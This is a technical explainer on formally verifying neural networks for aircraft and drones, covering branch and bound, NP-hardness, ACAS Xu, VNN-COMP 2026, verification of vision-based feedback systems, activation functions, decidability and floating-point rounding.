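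2. If the bound meets the specification, it crosses the region off.
3. If not, it tries some inputs from the region, and stops if one of them is a counterexample.
4. Otherwise it splits the region in two, adds both halves to the list and returns to the first step.

An empty list means the specification holds. In the example, the natural place to split is *x* = 0, where the first ReLU switches on. For negative *x*, both neurons output zero, so *y* = 0. For positive *x*, the first neuron outputs exactly *x*, and a slope of 0.5 for the second gives *y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, so these two cases complete the proof. Because the cases are independent, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor.

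### Why no known verifier is fast on every network

Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the network is a linear formula that it can solve exactly, so the splitting eventually ends. But *n* undecided neurons can produce 2*ⁿ* cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

A cleverer method might avoid most of these cases, but probably not on every network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "*a* or *b* or not *c*".

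The proof builds a network out of the formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*))

For each clause, the network computes a value that equals 1 if at least one of the clause's three terms is true and 0 if none is. For "not *c*", it uses 1 − *c*. The network then adds up these values, so with *n* clauses the total reaches *n* only if every clause is true. A few more neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether the total ever reaches *n* has solved the formula, and no known method solves all such formulas quickly.

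*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes using this construction to detect verifiers that give wrong answers. A hundred of the competition's test networks encode random 3-SAT formulas whose answers are known.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. In a real network, many neurons stay on or stay off throughout the input region being checked, so the verifier never has to split them into separate on and off cases.

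### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The best-known test case for formally verifying an aircraft's neural network is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft related to the one that large airliners must carry. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right that is either weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second). The advisory depends on seven inputs. Five describe the two aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds, and the other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

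Developers first stored the choices in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. Researchers replaced the table with one neural network and then, for speed, with 45 small ones, each for one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of separation. Together they take up less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in all, and five outputs, which are scores for the advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. With about 13,000 weights of four bytes each, one network takes up roughly 52 kB and would fit on the Pixhawk flight controller.

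Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient for the neural networks, because their inputs vary continuously and a network could give a bad advisory at an untested point between any two tested ones. But earlier verifiers had handled only networks with about 20 hidden neurons, or only input regions so small that no ReLU switched between active and inactive.

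The Reluplex verifier extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, the values before and after the ReLU. During the search, these values may not match the ReLU function, and the program repairs them as it goes. Only after five repairs to a neuron does the program split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. After splits on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds on the variables often determined which case applied to each of the others.

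The team checked ten specifications. These are the results, with the total computing time for the runs that finished:

| Specification | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 h |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 h |
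| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | all proved | 7.8 h and 3.5 h |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 h |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | counterexample | 11 h |
| Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 each | all proved | 50 h, 28 h and 5.5 h |

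The completed runs took about ten days in total. On eight easier questions with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each. The best general-purpose solver answered three, and two others answered none.

The 35 counterexamples to the second specification were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so if an aircraft is already turning, they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The team judged this acceptable, so the specification was at fault. The counterexample after "weak left" was a real error, because the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. The team planned to retrain the network.

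Proofs took much longer for larger sets of inputs. For one aircraft position, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same when no input changes by more than 0.01. Allowing changes of up to 0.1 raised the time to four hours on the same 300-neuron network.

### Does verification stop at a few thousand neurons?

The ACAS Xu questions are still in the annual competition. In 2026 the organisers gave each verifier up to 116 seconds for each of 186 questions, to fit the whole set into six hours. These are limits rather than measured times, but Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per network on the first specification alone. Entrants choose between 64 virtual processors and a data-centre graphics card, both far more powerful than the computer on a small drone. One team now rewrites old test networks, including ACAS Xu ones, into equivalent networks that are harder to verify, because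 it considers many of the established questions either too easy or too hard to tell modern verifiers apart.

Verification can handle networks with more than a few thousand neurons, so the claim that it stops there, which people still repeat in 2026, is literally false. The competition includes image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights and at least 17 convolutional layers. One such layer with 16 filters over a 32 by 32 image has 16,384 neurons. The people who proposed these networks first removed every image that plain bound propagation could verify, because those were too easy.

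Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, also ran α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers. It finished 95% of them within 1,000 seconds each. The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million weights. Its 18 questions cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A network's inclusion in the competition does not show that any verifier answered the harder questions about it.

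A network with few neurons can also be hard to verify. Reluplex could not resolve its first specification for four of the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. The number of neurons that can switch on or off within the input set matters more than the total, and it depends on the size of the set and how engineers trained the network.

Kaulen trained his classifiers to be easy to verify, which made them less accurate. As in the earlier example, the specification required the label to stay the same when every pixel changed by up to two brightness levels. On 32 by 32 pixel photographs, one network labelled 83.5% of the images correctly, and for 66.0% the label was both correct and proven stable. A wider network labelled 85.4% correctly, but only 60.3% were both correct and proven stable, and timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. When the pixels could change by up to eight levels, the share with proofs fell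 to about 35%.

It is less clear how close verifiers have come to handling a drone's detector. The competition has more than one task based on YOLO, the same family as the Swedish drone's detector. One uses a simplified YOLOv2 with a much smaller core, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. A 640 by 640 image has about 150 times as many pixels. Another uses a network of about 100,000 weights and lets only two input values vary. The network closest in size to the drone's detector comes from Collins Aerospace. It has 1.8 million weights and 1.2 million input values, as many as a 640 by 640 colour image. Verifiers had six hours in total to answer its six questions, but as with VGGNet-16, the listing does not show that any of them did.

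An error in the verifier can also make its answer wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one set of questions contains counterexamples hidden to catch false proofs. Vibecheck, the program that came second, was written largely by an AI coding assistant over two months. It may be no worse than other research software, but an aviation authority would want more evidence than a competition score before relying on it.

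Rounding is a subtler problem, because many proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues said their precautions did not guarantee a sound result. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so in principle one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. The new rules allow no tolerance on the inputs and run every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. This makes the verdicts repeatable on the organisers' machines, but it does not help with an aircraft whose board rounds differently, as the board in Michelson and colleagues' tests apparently did.

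### From one answer to a whole flight

Even if every ACAS Xu network met all ten specifications, two aircraft could still collide. Each specification covers one advisory at one moment, but the advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next input. To cover a flight, the verifier has to include the aircraft's motion. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step as

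*s*′ = *s* + (*F*(*s*) + *u*(*s*) + ε) δ

Here *s* is the state, such as position and speed, *F* describes how the aircraft moves by itself, *u* is the network's command, ε is a disturbance such as a gust, and δ is the length of the step. Applying the step to every state in a starting set *X*₀, with every permitted disturbance, gives the set *X*₁ of states that the aircraft can reach. Repeating this gives *X*₂, *X*₃ and so on. The flight is safe if none of these sets contains an unsafe state and every starting state leads to the goal.

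Nobody can compute these sets exactly for a realistic aircraft, so programs enclose each one in a simpler shape, such as a box. Suppose that after one step the drone is either left of its path and moving right, or right of its path and moving left. A box around those states also contains "right of the path and moving right", which never happens. The program computes the next step from the whole box, including states that never happen. Some of those states move even farther right, so the next box has to be bigger still. If each step made the enclosure only 5% wider than it should be, it would be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps, which is 3.3 seconds of flight at 30 decisions a second. The program then reports a possible crash that could not happen in a real flight.

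Smaller starting sets and tighter shapes reduce the errors but take more computing. Another option is to work backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that might lead to them. If that set contains none of the starting states, the aircraft is safe. Working backwards through a network is difficult, partly because a ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so an output of zero does not reveal the input. The team's algorithm, FaBRIC, combines both directions so that errors build up over fewer steps.

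### A glider with eleven neurons

The flight itself can become the obstacle to verification, even for a very small drone. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated centimetre-scale glider modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. Such gliders might one day measure weather or pollution as they drift. The only control moves the centre of mass forwards or backwards, and the aim is to descend in a straight line. The network had six inputs, three hidden layers with 6, 4 and 1 neurons, and one output. The team trained it to copy a conventional controller in nine simulated flights.

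They wanted to prove that from any starting state, the glider eventually comes within a small distance of the line and stays there. No available tool could prove this, so they proved parts of it. Marabou, the verifier they used for the network, cannot handle equations of motion, and CORA, the program they used for the flight, covers only a limited time.

For the network alone, one specification required a command to pitch down whenever the glider was more than a certain distance above the line, and another required a command to pitch up whenever it was more than a certain distance below. For the ordinary network, the smallest distances at which the team could prove these specifications were 46 above the line and 42 below, although the positions along one axis in the training data ran only from about 0.5 to 42. Training against misleading inputs lowered the distance above the line to 30 but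 left the distance below at 42. Kessler and colleagues describe regions this wide as useless in practice. A specification that commands should stay moderate near the line failed at every distance they tried.

The specifications may be part of the problem. The rule "above the line, pitch down" does not account for a glider that is above the line but already diving fast. Such a glider should probably pitch up, and the team wrote a separate specification requiring this.

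For the whole flight, the full equations of motion produced more terms than the software could handle, so the team simplified the equations. Even then, the enclosures grew until the program crashed. The analysis worked only when the team fixed five of the six starting values, let the starting height vary between 1.43 and 4.29, cut that range into slices and took steps of 0.01 seconds. Some runs took more than eight hours for a 20-second flight. The specially trained network provably ended within 2 units of the line and the ordinary one did not, although the team warns that the first may simply have been the better controller. The simulation had two dimensions and no turbulence.

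A modern verifier can easily handle a network of eleven neurons. Verification was difficult because of the aerodynamics and the thousands of steps, and a larger drone in real wind has more complex aerodynamics and needs more steps.

### Nobody can define a person in pixels

The glider's network received six meaningful numbers, but when the input is a camera image, the obstacle is writing the specification, as it was for the radar vehicle. Consider the rule "if a person is below the drone, do not release the load". It would need a formula that identifies people in the image even if they are lying down, wearing white in the snow or half hidden by a tree, and engineers who had such a formula could use it instead of the network.

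The usual substitute is to prove that the label stays the same when a chosen photograph changes slightly. The competition's task with the simplified YOLOv2 is an example. Its specification holds if at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the object after a slight change to the pixels, even if the detector also reports two vehicles that do not exist.

Changes to individual pixels hardly resemble anything that happens in flight. MetaRoom, another set of questions in the competition, uses more realistic camera movements, but some are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The Swedish drone moves 60,000 times as far in the 30 ms it takes to process a frame. Proofs of this kind can show that a network is not absurdly sensitive to small changes around chosen images, but they don't cover the next photograph the drone takes.

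### Replacing the camera with a network that draws

To write specifications without mentioning pixels, researchers train a second network, a renderer, to generate the image the camera would capture in a given state. They feed this image to the first network, so the combined network takes in a state, such as the distance to an obstacle, and outputs a command. Engineers can then specify that the vehicle must stop in time and verify this requirement as they would for the glider.

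Earlier renderers were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce varied images from random numbers. Those numbers have no physical meaning, so if a proof covers every value between −1 and 1, we still can't tell which weather it covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a world model, a network that learns to generate what a system would observe, whose adjustable numbers represent physical conditions such as lighting. A proof that covers a range of these numbers therefore covers a known range of conditions.

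They tested the verification on a simulated car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle, using camera images of 32 by 32 pixels and 20 decisions a second. They divided the range of starting distances (up to 60 m) and speeds (up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as verified if the car stops in time from every state in it, under every image the renderer can draw, and as falsified if one simulated run fails.

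| Renderer | Verification by | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | an earlier team (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Working backwards from the collision decided 3,774 of the 6,536 verified greyscale cells, more than any other technique. Bounding several steps together, which should reduce the growth of the enclosures, decided only three, and the team does not yet know why. The team had not yet analysed most of the undecided colour cells, and estimated that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor, so this work would be done on the ground.

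The network's decisions can explain only a small part of the 35% of cells that were falsified, because in most of them the car could not have stopped in time. With the benchmark's figures, full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so stopping from 30 m/s takes 57 m. From nearly a third of the starting states, the car would hit the obstacle even if it braked fully from the first moment.

The colour result also depends on using a convolutional network in place of the benchmark's original network for estimating distance. The original uses attention, a mechanism that current methods bound poorly. In about 10 GPU-hours, the team could verify 120 cells with the replacement and 10 with the original. But the replacement was less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 m compared with 0.17 m for the original.

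All these guarantees apply to images drawn by the renderer. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely these match images outside its training data. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, the world model scored 0.82 in colour, while the older GAN, which has 130 times as many weights, scored 0.49. The improvement is large, but the comparison images came from a driving simulator, and no proof connects the renderer's images to those of a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues also tested the renderer on images of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. It again reproduced the images more faithfully than the GANs, but they ran no verification for this task.

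An engineer could train such a renderer to draw people in the snow under a drone, and specify that the detector must report anyone within 10 m of the point directly below the drone. The proof would cover only the postures, clothes and light that the renderer can produce. If the training images contained nobody lying under a white tarpaulin, the detector could miss a person under one even though the proof was valid.

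## Why do non-linear activation functions make the proof harder?

Once engineers have a specification, the verifier has to deal with the network's activation functions. Without them, all the layers would collapse into one. For two layers,

*W*₂(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*W*₂*W*₁)*x* + (*W*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

and further layers merge in the same way. Each output is then a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If every input may change by up to ε, the output can rise by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which a program can add up in one pass even for the 1.2 million numbers in a 640 by 640 colour image. If the set of inputs has other straight-sided limits, linear programming, a fast standard method for maximising a sum under such limits, finds the exact maximum.

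A purely linear network would be useless as a detector, so the verifier must always handle some non-linear function. The function's shape determines how much harder the proof is.

### ReLU needs one split

ReLU is non-linear too, but it consists of two straight pieces. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum *z* can be anything from −1 to 2. ReLU's graph runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (2, 2). A relaxation is a simpler region that encloses the graph and replaces it in the proof, and the tightest one here is the triangle with those three corners. Its upper side is the line

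*y* = (2/3)(*z* + 1)

The gap between this line and ReLU is largest at *z* = 0, where the line is at 2/3 and ReLU is at 0. The verifier therefore has to allow for outputs of up to 2/3 at that point, although the neuron only outputs 0.

Splitting the range at zero removes the error completely, because the output is exactly 0 from −1 to 0 and exactly *z* from 0 to 2.

### Tanh never becomes straight

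Tanh bends on every interval, however short, so no finite number of splits makes its straight-line bounds exact. Splitting only makes the error smaller. If a straight line joins the two ends of a piece of width *h*, the line differs from tanh by at most

0.77 *h*² / 8

where 0.77 is the largest value that tanh's second derivative reaches. To keep the error below 0.01 on the interval from −1 to 2, *h* can be at most 0.32, which takes 10 equal pieces. An error below 0.001 takes 30.

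Five neurons would give 2⁵ = 32 cases for ReLU and 10⁵ = 100,000 for tanh. Real verifiers almost never work through them all, because branch and bound splits a neuron only where the bound is too loose. Many tanh neurons need no splitting. For example, if a neuron's input can only vary between 0.1 and 0.2, a single straight line is within 0.001 of tanh.

The number of pieces needed depends on the gap between the network's true maximum output and the limit to be proved. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of five tanh neurons, and the true maximum is 0.5. With an error of 0.01 per neuron, the bound is at most 0.05 too high, which is enough to prove that the output stays below 0.6. Proving that it stays below 0.501 would require an error of 0.0002 per neuron, which takes 66 pieces each over the same interval. ReLU neurons would need at most two pieces each for either limit.

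### Tangents and chords

Verifiers usually enclose a curve between two straight lines. For positive *z*, tanh curves downwards, so a chord (a line joining two points on the curve) lies below it and a tangent lies above it. For negative *z*, tanh curves upwards, so the chord lies above it and the tangent lies below it.

An interval that includes both sides of zero is more awkward. The chord from −1 to 2 has a slope of 0.58, but tanh starts with a slope of only 0.42, so the curve dips below the chord at first and rises above it later. The chord is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The verifier can use a tangent on each side instead, which gives these bounds, rounded outwards to be safe:

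0.58*z* − 0.21 ≤ tanh *z* ≤ 0.79*z* + 0.07

Li and colleagues describe the same construction for the sine function. The construction also works for sigmoid, which is tanh stretched to twice the width, halved in height and moved up. The stretching makes sigmoid flatter, and 4 pieces are enough to keep the error below 0.01 on the interval from −1 to 2.

*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) encloses activation functions with quadratic inequalities instead of straight lines. For ReLU, the conditions *y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z* and *y*(*y* − *z*) = 0 describe the graph exactly. For tanh, a program fits quadratic curves to sample points, then proves that each one bounds the function over a limited interval. The proof method accepts only polynomials, so the program first replaces tanh with a polynomial and allows for the difference.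 The resulting region is tighter than a generic one, but it still contains points that are not on the tanh curve.

### Functions that dip, and products

GELU, which is common in language models, multiplies *z* by the probability that a normally distributed random number is below *z*. It is close to *z* for large positive *z* and close to 0 for very negative *z*. In between, as *z* increases, it falls to about −0.17 near *z* = −0.75 and then rises, so its values at the ends of an interval don't always give the range of outputs. For example, GELU is about −0.05 at *z* = −2 and 0 at *z* = 0, but it reaches −0.17 between them. Its curvature also changes direction twice, at about *z* = −1.4 and *z* = 1.4, so the verifier has more combinations of tangents and chords to consider. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable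 Activation Functions* that bound propagation can give coarse results over large input ranges for functions that both rise and fall.

The Swedish drone's detector, YOLOv8, has a similar function. In its standard form, it uses Swish, also called SiLU, which multiplies *z* by the sigmoid of *z*. A verifier has to treat Swish as one function to get good bounds. If it bounds *z* and the sigmoid separately on the interval from −1 to 2, it has to allow for *z* = −1 together with the sigmoid's value at *z* = 2. This gives a lower bound of −0.88, although Swish never falls below −0.27 on that interval.

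The attention layers in language models multiply numbers that vary separately. The usual bounds for a product *xy* are flat planes called McCormick envelopes. If *x* and *y* can each be anything from −1 to 1, the two lower planes are

*xy* ≥ *x* + *y* − 1 and *xy* ≥ −*x* − *y* − 1

At *x* = *y* = 0, both lower planes give −1 and the upper planes give 1, although the product *xy* is 0. Cutting the range of *x* in half halves the largest error, but no number of cuts removes it.

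Attention involves many products. Comparing every word in a 100-word description with every other, using 64 numbers per word, takes 640,000 multiplications in one part of one layer. Attention then applies softmax, which turns the results into proportions using exponentials and division, and multiplies again. The errors build up at every stage, which helps explain why Akinwande and colleagues verified far more cases after replacing an attention network with a convolutional one. This build-up also makes it harder to verify a language model that chooses a drone's mission actions.

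### Choosing where to split

Branch and bound still works with these functions, but the verifier has to choose the point at which it splits each neuron's range. For ReLU, the only sensible choice is zero. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, present a method called GenBaB that chooses the point by measuring the area left between the upper and lower lines. For a neuron whose input ranges from *l* to *u*, it looks for the splitting point *p* that minimises

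∫ₗᵖ (upper₁ − lower₁) d*z* + ∫ₚᵘ (upper₂ − lower₂) d*z*

where the numbered lines are the bounds on the left and right pieces. These are the areas for the interval from −1 to 2, using the best pair of lines on each piece:

| Splitting point | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 (the middle) | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

Before any split, tanh has tighter bounds than ReLU. After a split, ReLU has the tighter bounds, but only because splitting at zero makes them exact. Zero is a poor place to split tanh here because it leaves more than twice as much area between the bounds as a split near 0.9.

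Finding the best point for every neuron during a proof would take too long, so GenBaB calculates the best points beforehand for a grid of possible ranges and saves them in a table. During the proof, it looks up the range closest to the neuron's actual range. The same table works for every question about the same network.

Some neurons feed more than one non-linear function. In an LSTM, a type of network with a memory that it updates at each step, the same number goes into both a tanh and a multiplication, so a split affects the bounds on both. GenBaB chooses the split point that minimises the total area between the bounds for the two functions, which is 0.86 in one of the team's illustrations.

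The verifier also has to choose which neuron to split. Recomputing the whole network's bounds for every candidate would be slow, so GenBaB uses straight-line bounds it has already calculated to estimate how much each split would improve the bounds, then splits the neuron with the largest estimated improvement.

Shi and colleagues report the largest gains for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations, the share of questions verified rose from 4% to 60%. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN. However, the other 40% of questions remained unproved, and the network was tiny compared with a drone's detector. With a curved function, unlike with ReLU, the splitting can go on forever if the output exactly reaches the limit.

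### Replacing curves with straight pieces

A verifier built for ReLU can also handle tanh if someone first replaces each curve with a chain of straight pieces and keeps track of the error. Any such chain is a sum of ReLUs. A chain that starts with slope *m*₀ and changes to slope *m*₁ at *z*₁, to *m*₂ at *z*₂ and so on is

*c* + *m*₀*z* + (*m*₁ − *m*₀) ReLU(*z* − *z*₁) + (*m*₂ − *m*₁) ReLU(*z* − *z*₂) + …

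Approximating tanh with ten linear pieces takes nine ReLUs, so a tanh network with 300 neurons would become a ReLU network with 2,700. This adds fewer cases to check than the number of ReLUs suggests, because the nine ReLUs that replace each neuron switch on in a fixed order and allow only 10 on/off combinations instead of 2⁹ = 512.

Schwartz and colleagues consider five pieces enough to approximate sigmoid or tanh well. On the interval from −1 to 2, five equal pieces keep the error for tanh below 0.035. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how strongly the error affects the output, which varies from neuron to neuron. The team proves that the network's total error is at most a weighted sum of the neurons' errors, and uses this bound to decide which neurons get more pieces.

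For example, suppose two tanh neurons share 12 pieces, and an error in neuron A affects the output eight times as much as an error in neuron B. With *k* equal pieces, each neuron's error is at most 0.87/*k*². If each neuron gets six pieces, the total error is at most 0.22. Giving A eight pieces and B four cuts this limit by about a quarter, to 0.16. Finding the best division for a whole network is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items that fit within a bag's weight limit. This problem is hard in theory, but good practical methods exist.

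The team tested the idea on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shapes of their activation functions during training, with between 20 and 22,000 adjustable numbers. The method consistently produced narrower output ranges than giving every neuron the same number of pieces, and it took roughly the same total time. For small networks, preparing the pieces could take long compared with the proof itself, but engineers can reuse the pieces for many questions about the same network. The gain may be smaller for an ordinary tanh controller, because the tested networks have unusual activation functions.

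Some programs work with the exact formula for tanh but allow a small tolerance, usually written δ. A δ-complete solver, such as dReal, either proves that no counterexample exists or reports that one would exist if the conditions were loosened by δ. For example, if an output must stay below 0.6 and δ is 0.01, the solver may report an input that produces 0.595, which is still within the limit. Engineers have to run the network on the reported input to check whether it causes a real violation. Li and colleagues say that such solvers typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, and that α,β-CROWN can answer many of the same questions much faster.

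### Does a complete method even exist?

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but a program that tries every on-and-off combination of the network's units will eventually finish. For tanh and sigmoid, nobody knows whether any program can always finish with an exact answer.

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) traced this difficulty to a question the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. A procedure exists that decides any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparisons. Tarski asked whether one exists when the statements may also include the exponential function *e*ˣ, and the question is still open. Sigmoid and tanh are fractions made of exponentials. Isac and colleagues considered networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU, and proved that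 an exact method for verifying all of them exists only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

Some other smooth functions have a known minimum difficulty. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) lists earlier results by Wurm for networks that can also pass numbers through unchanged. Exact verification with the exponential function, ELU (a version of ReLU with an exponential curve below zero), arctan or the bell-shaped Gaussian is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The link is plausible because the exponential, for example, turns addition, which every network can do, into multiplication, which polynomials need (*e*ᵃ⁺ᵇ = *e*ᵃ × *e*ᵇ). The list does not include tanh, sigmoid or GELU.

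Allowing a small tolerance makes the problem NP-complete again. In the version that Bournez and colleagues study, the program must answer "yes" if some permitted input brings the output within δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is correct. With a limit of 0.6 and δ = 0.01, the answer must be "yes" if the output can reach 0.59 and "no" if it always stays below 0.58. This test is cautious, because a network that peaks at 0.595 fails even though it obeys the limit, but an aircraft designer can probably accept that.

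The theorem requires the activation function to be continuous, quick to compute and not a polynomial. Around at least one point, the function must have a well-defined, non-zero slope that varies continuously. A program must also be able to compute an upper bound on how steep the function gets. Tanh, sigmoid, GELU and Swish qualify, but the theorem does not cover softmax or attention.

A tolerance therefore guarantees that some method will finish, but not that it will finish soon. Making the layers smaller does not guarantee this either, because the hardness result holds even for networks with at most six neurons in each hidden layer, or four for ReLU networks. Such narrow networks are hard to verify because of their depth.

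Running a network repeatedly has the same effect as adding layers, and a flight controller's network runs many times a second. Bournez and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with layers of four neurons can imitate any computer program if it is repeatedly fed its own output. With no limit on the number of steps, no method can always decide whether such a network ever reaches a forbidden state. A real flight has a limited number of steps, though, and the proof uses artificial networks that magnify small differences fourfold at each simulated step. The team believes networks that never magnify differences are easier to verify over long runs, but has not proved it.

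### The aircraft rounds its numbers

All these proofs concern functions of real numbers, but the mission computer rounds the result of nearly every calculation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show how this can break a proof with SoftSign, a cheap substitute for sigmoid:

SoftSign(*x*) = *x* / (|*x*| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, the function never gives a smaller output for a larger input. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. The drop is tiny, but it means that a proof that the function never decreases would not hold for the code on the aircraft.

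ReLU either keeps a number or replaces it with zero, so it adds no rounding error of its own. But tanh depends on a mathematical library, and the C language standard leaves the details of such functions to whoever writes the library, so two boards can compute slightly different values of tanh from the same input. The CORE-MATH library rounds every result correctly using formally verified methods, but some of its functions use 128-bit numbers, which most tools for checking software do not support.

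A ReLU network still has rounding errors in its weighted sums. In floating-point arithmetic, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*), so the result depends on the order of addition. Graphics processors and fast software often change that order.

One response is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 weights. They knew the right answer for every program, in some cases because they had built the program to have that answer. For activation functions, they could check every possible input, since a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values.

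On average, the software verifiers answered 11% of the questions correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the remaining 86%. About one in five of the verdicts they gave was therefore wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for functions such as tanh made little difference. Many of the tools improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after the team published an earlier version of the test set, but the 2025 version has had a more moderate effect so far. For now, software verifiers cannot replace real-number verifiers, which can handle some networks with more than a million neurons.

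A more practical approach for a small controller is to keep the real-number proof and leave a margin for rounding. Engineers could run the aircraft's own tanh function on all 4.3 billion inputs, which takes 43 seconds at 100 million a second, and record its largest error. Raising the upper line and lowering the lower line by that amount would make them valid for the code as well. The weighted sums also need an allowance, because in 32-bit arithmetic rounding can change the sum of 1,000 numbers, added in any order, by at most about 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values. The allowances grow from layer to layer, so this works best for shallow networks whose specifications leave some margin.

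### Choosing a network that is easier to verify

Engineers still designing a network can avoid some of these problems by using only ReLU. This is probably the best choice for a collision-avoidance network or a small flight controller, because ReLU is exactly linear on each side of a single split and adds no rounding error. The proof can still be hard, and Reluplex failed to prove its first specification for four of the ACAS Xu networks.

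Hard tanh, like ReLU, is made of straight pieces. It equals *z* between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range, so a verifier can represent it exactly with two splits. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) covers such alternatives to ReLU. Hard tanh differs from tanh by as much as 0.24, so replacing one with the other changes the network's behaviour, and engineers would have to retrain the network and measure its accuracy again. The same applies to replacing Swish with ReLU in the Swedish drone's detector. That would simplify each neuron, but the detector would be just as large and there would still be no definition of a radar vehicle.

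ReLU can be the harder function for some cryptographic techniques, which can only add and multiply. These techniques replace activation functions with polynomials, which approximate smooth curves well but fit corners like the one in ReLU badly. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) prove in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* that the resulting error eventually becomes much smaller for GELU than for ReLU. A team that wants both formal verification and cryptographic guarantees may have to decide which matters more.

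Another option is to store the activation function as a table. With 8-bit inputs, tanh has only 256 possible inputs, so a table of 256 bytes can hold every output. The aircraft no longer depends on a mathematical library, and the verifier can read the exact function from the table. But the graph of a table is a staircase with up to 255 steps, and splitting at every step would give the verifier far more cases than ten straight pieces would. It would do better to enclose the staircase between two lines and split only where necessary. With inputs from −4 to 4 and outputs from −1 to 1, the staircase stays within about 0.02 of tanh, which adds little to the width of the bounds. A table with 16-bit inputs and outputs would be much closer to the curve but would take up 128 kB, an eighth of the Pixhawk's working memory.

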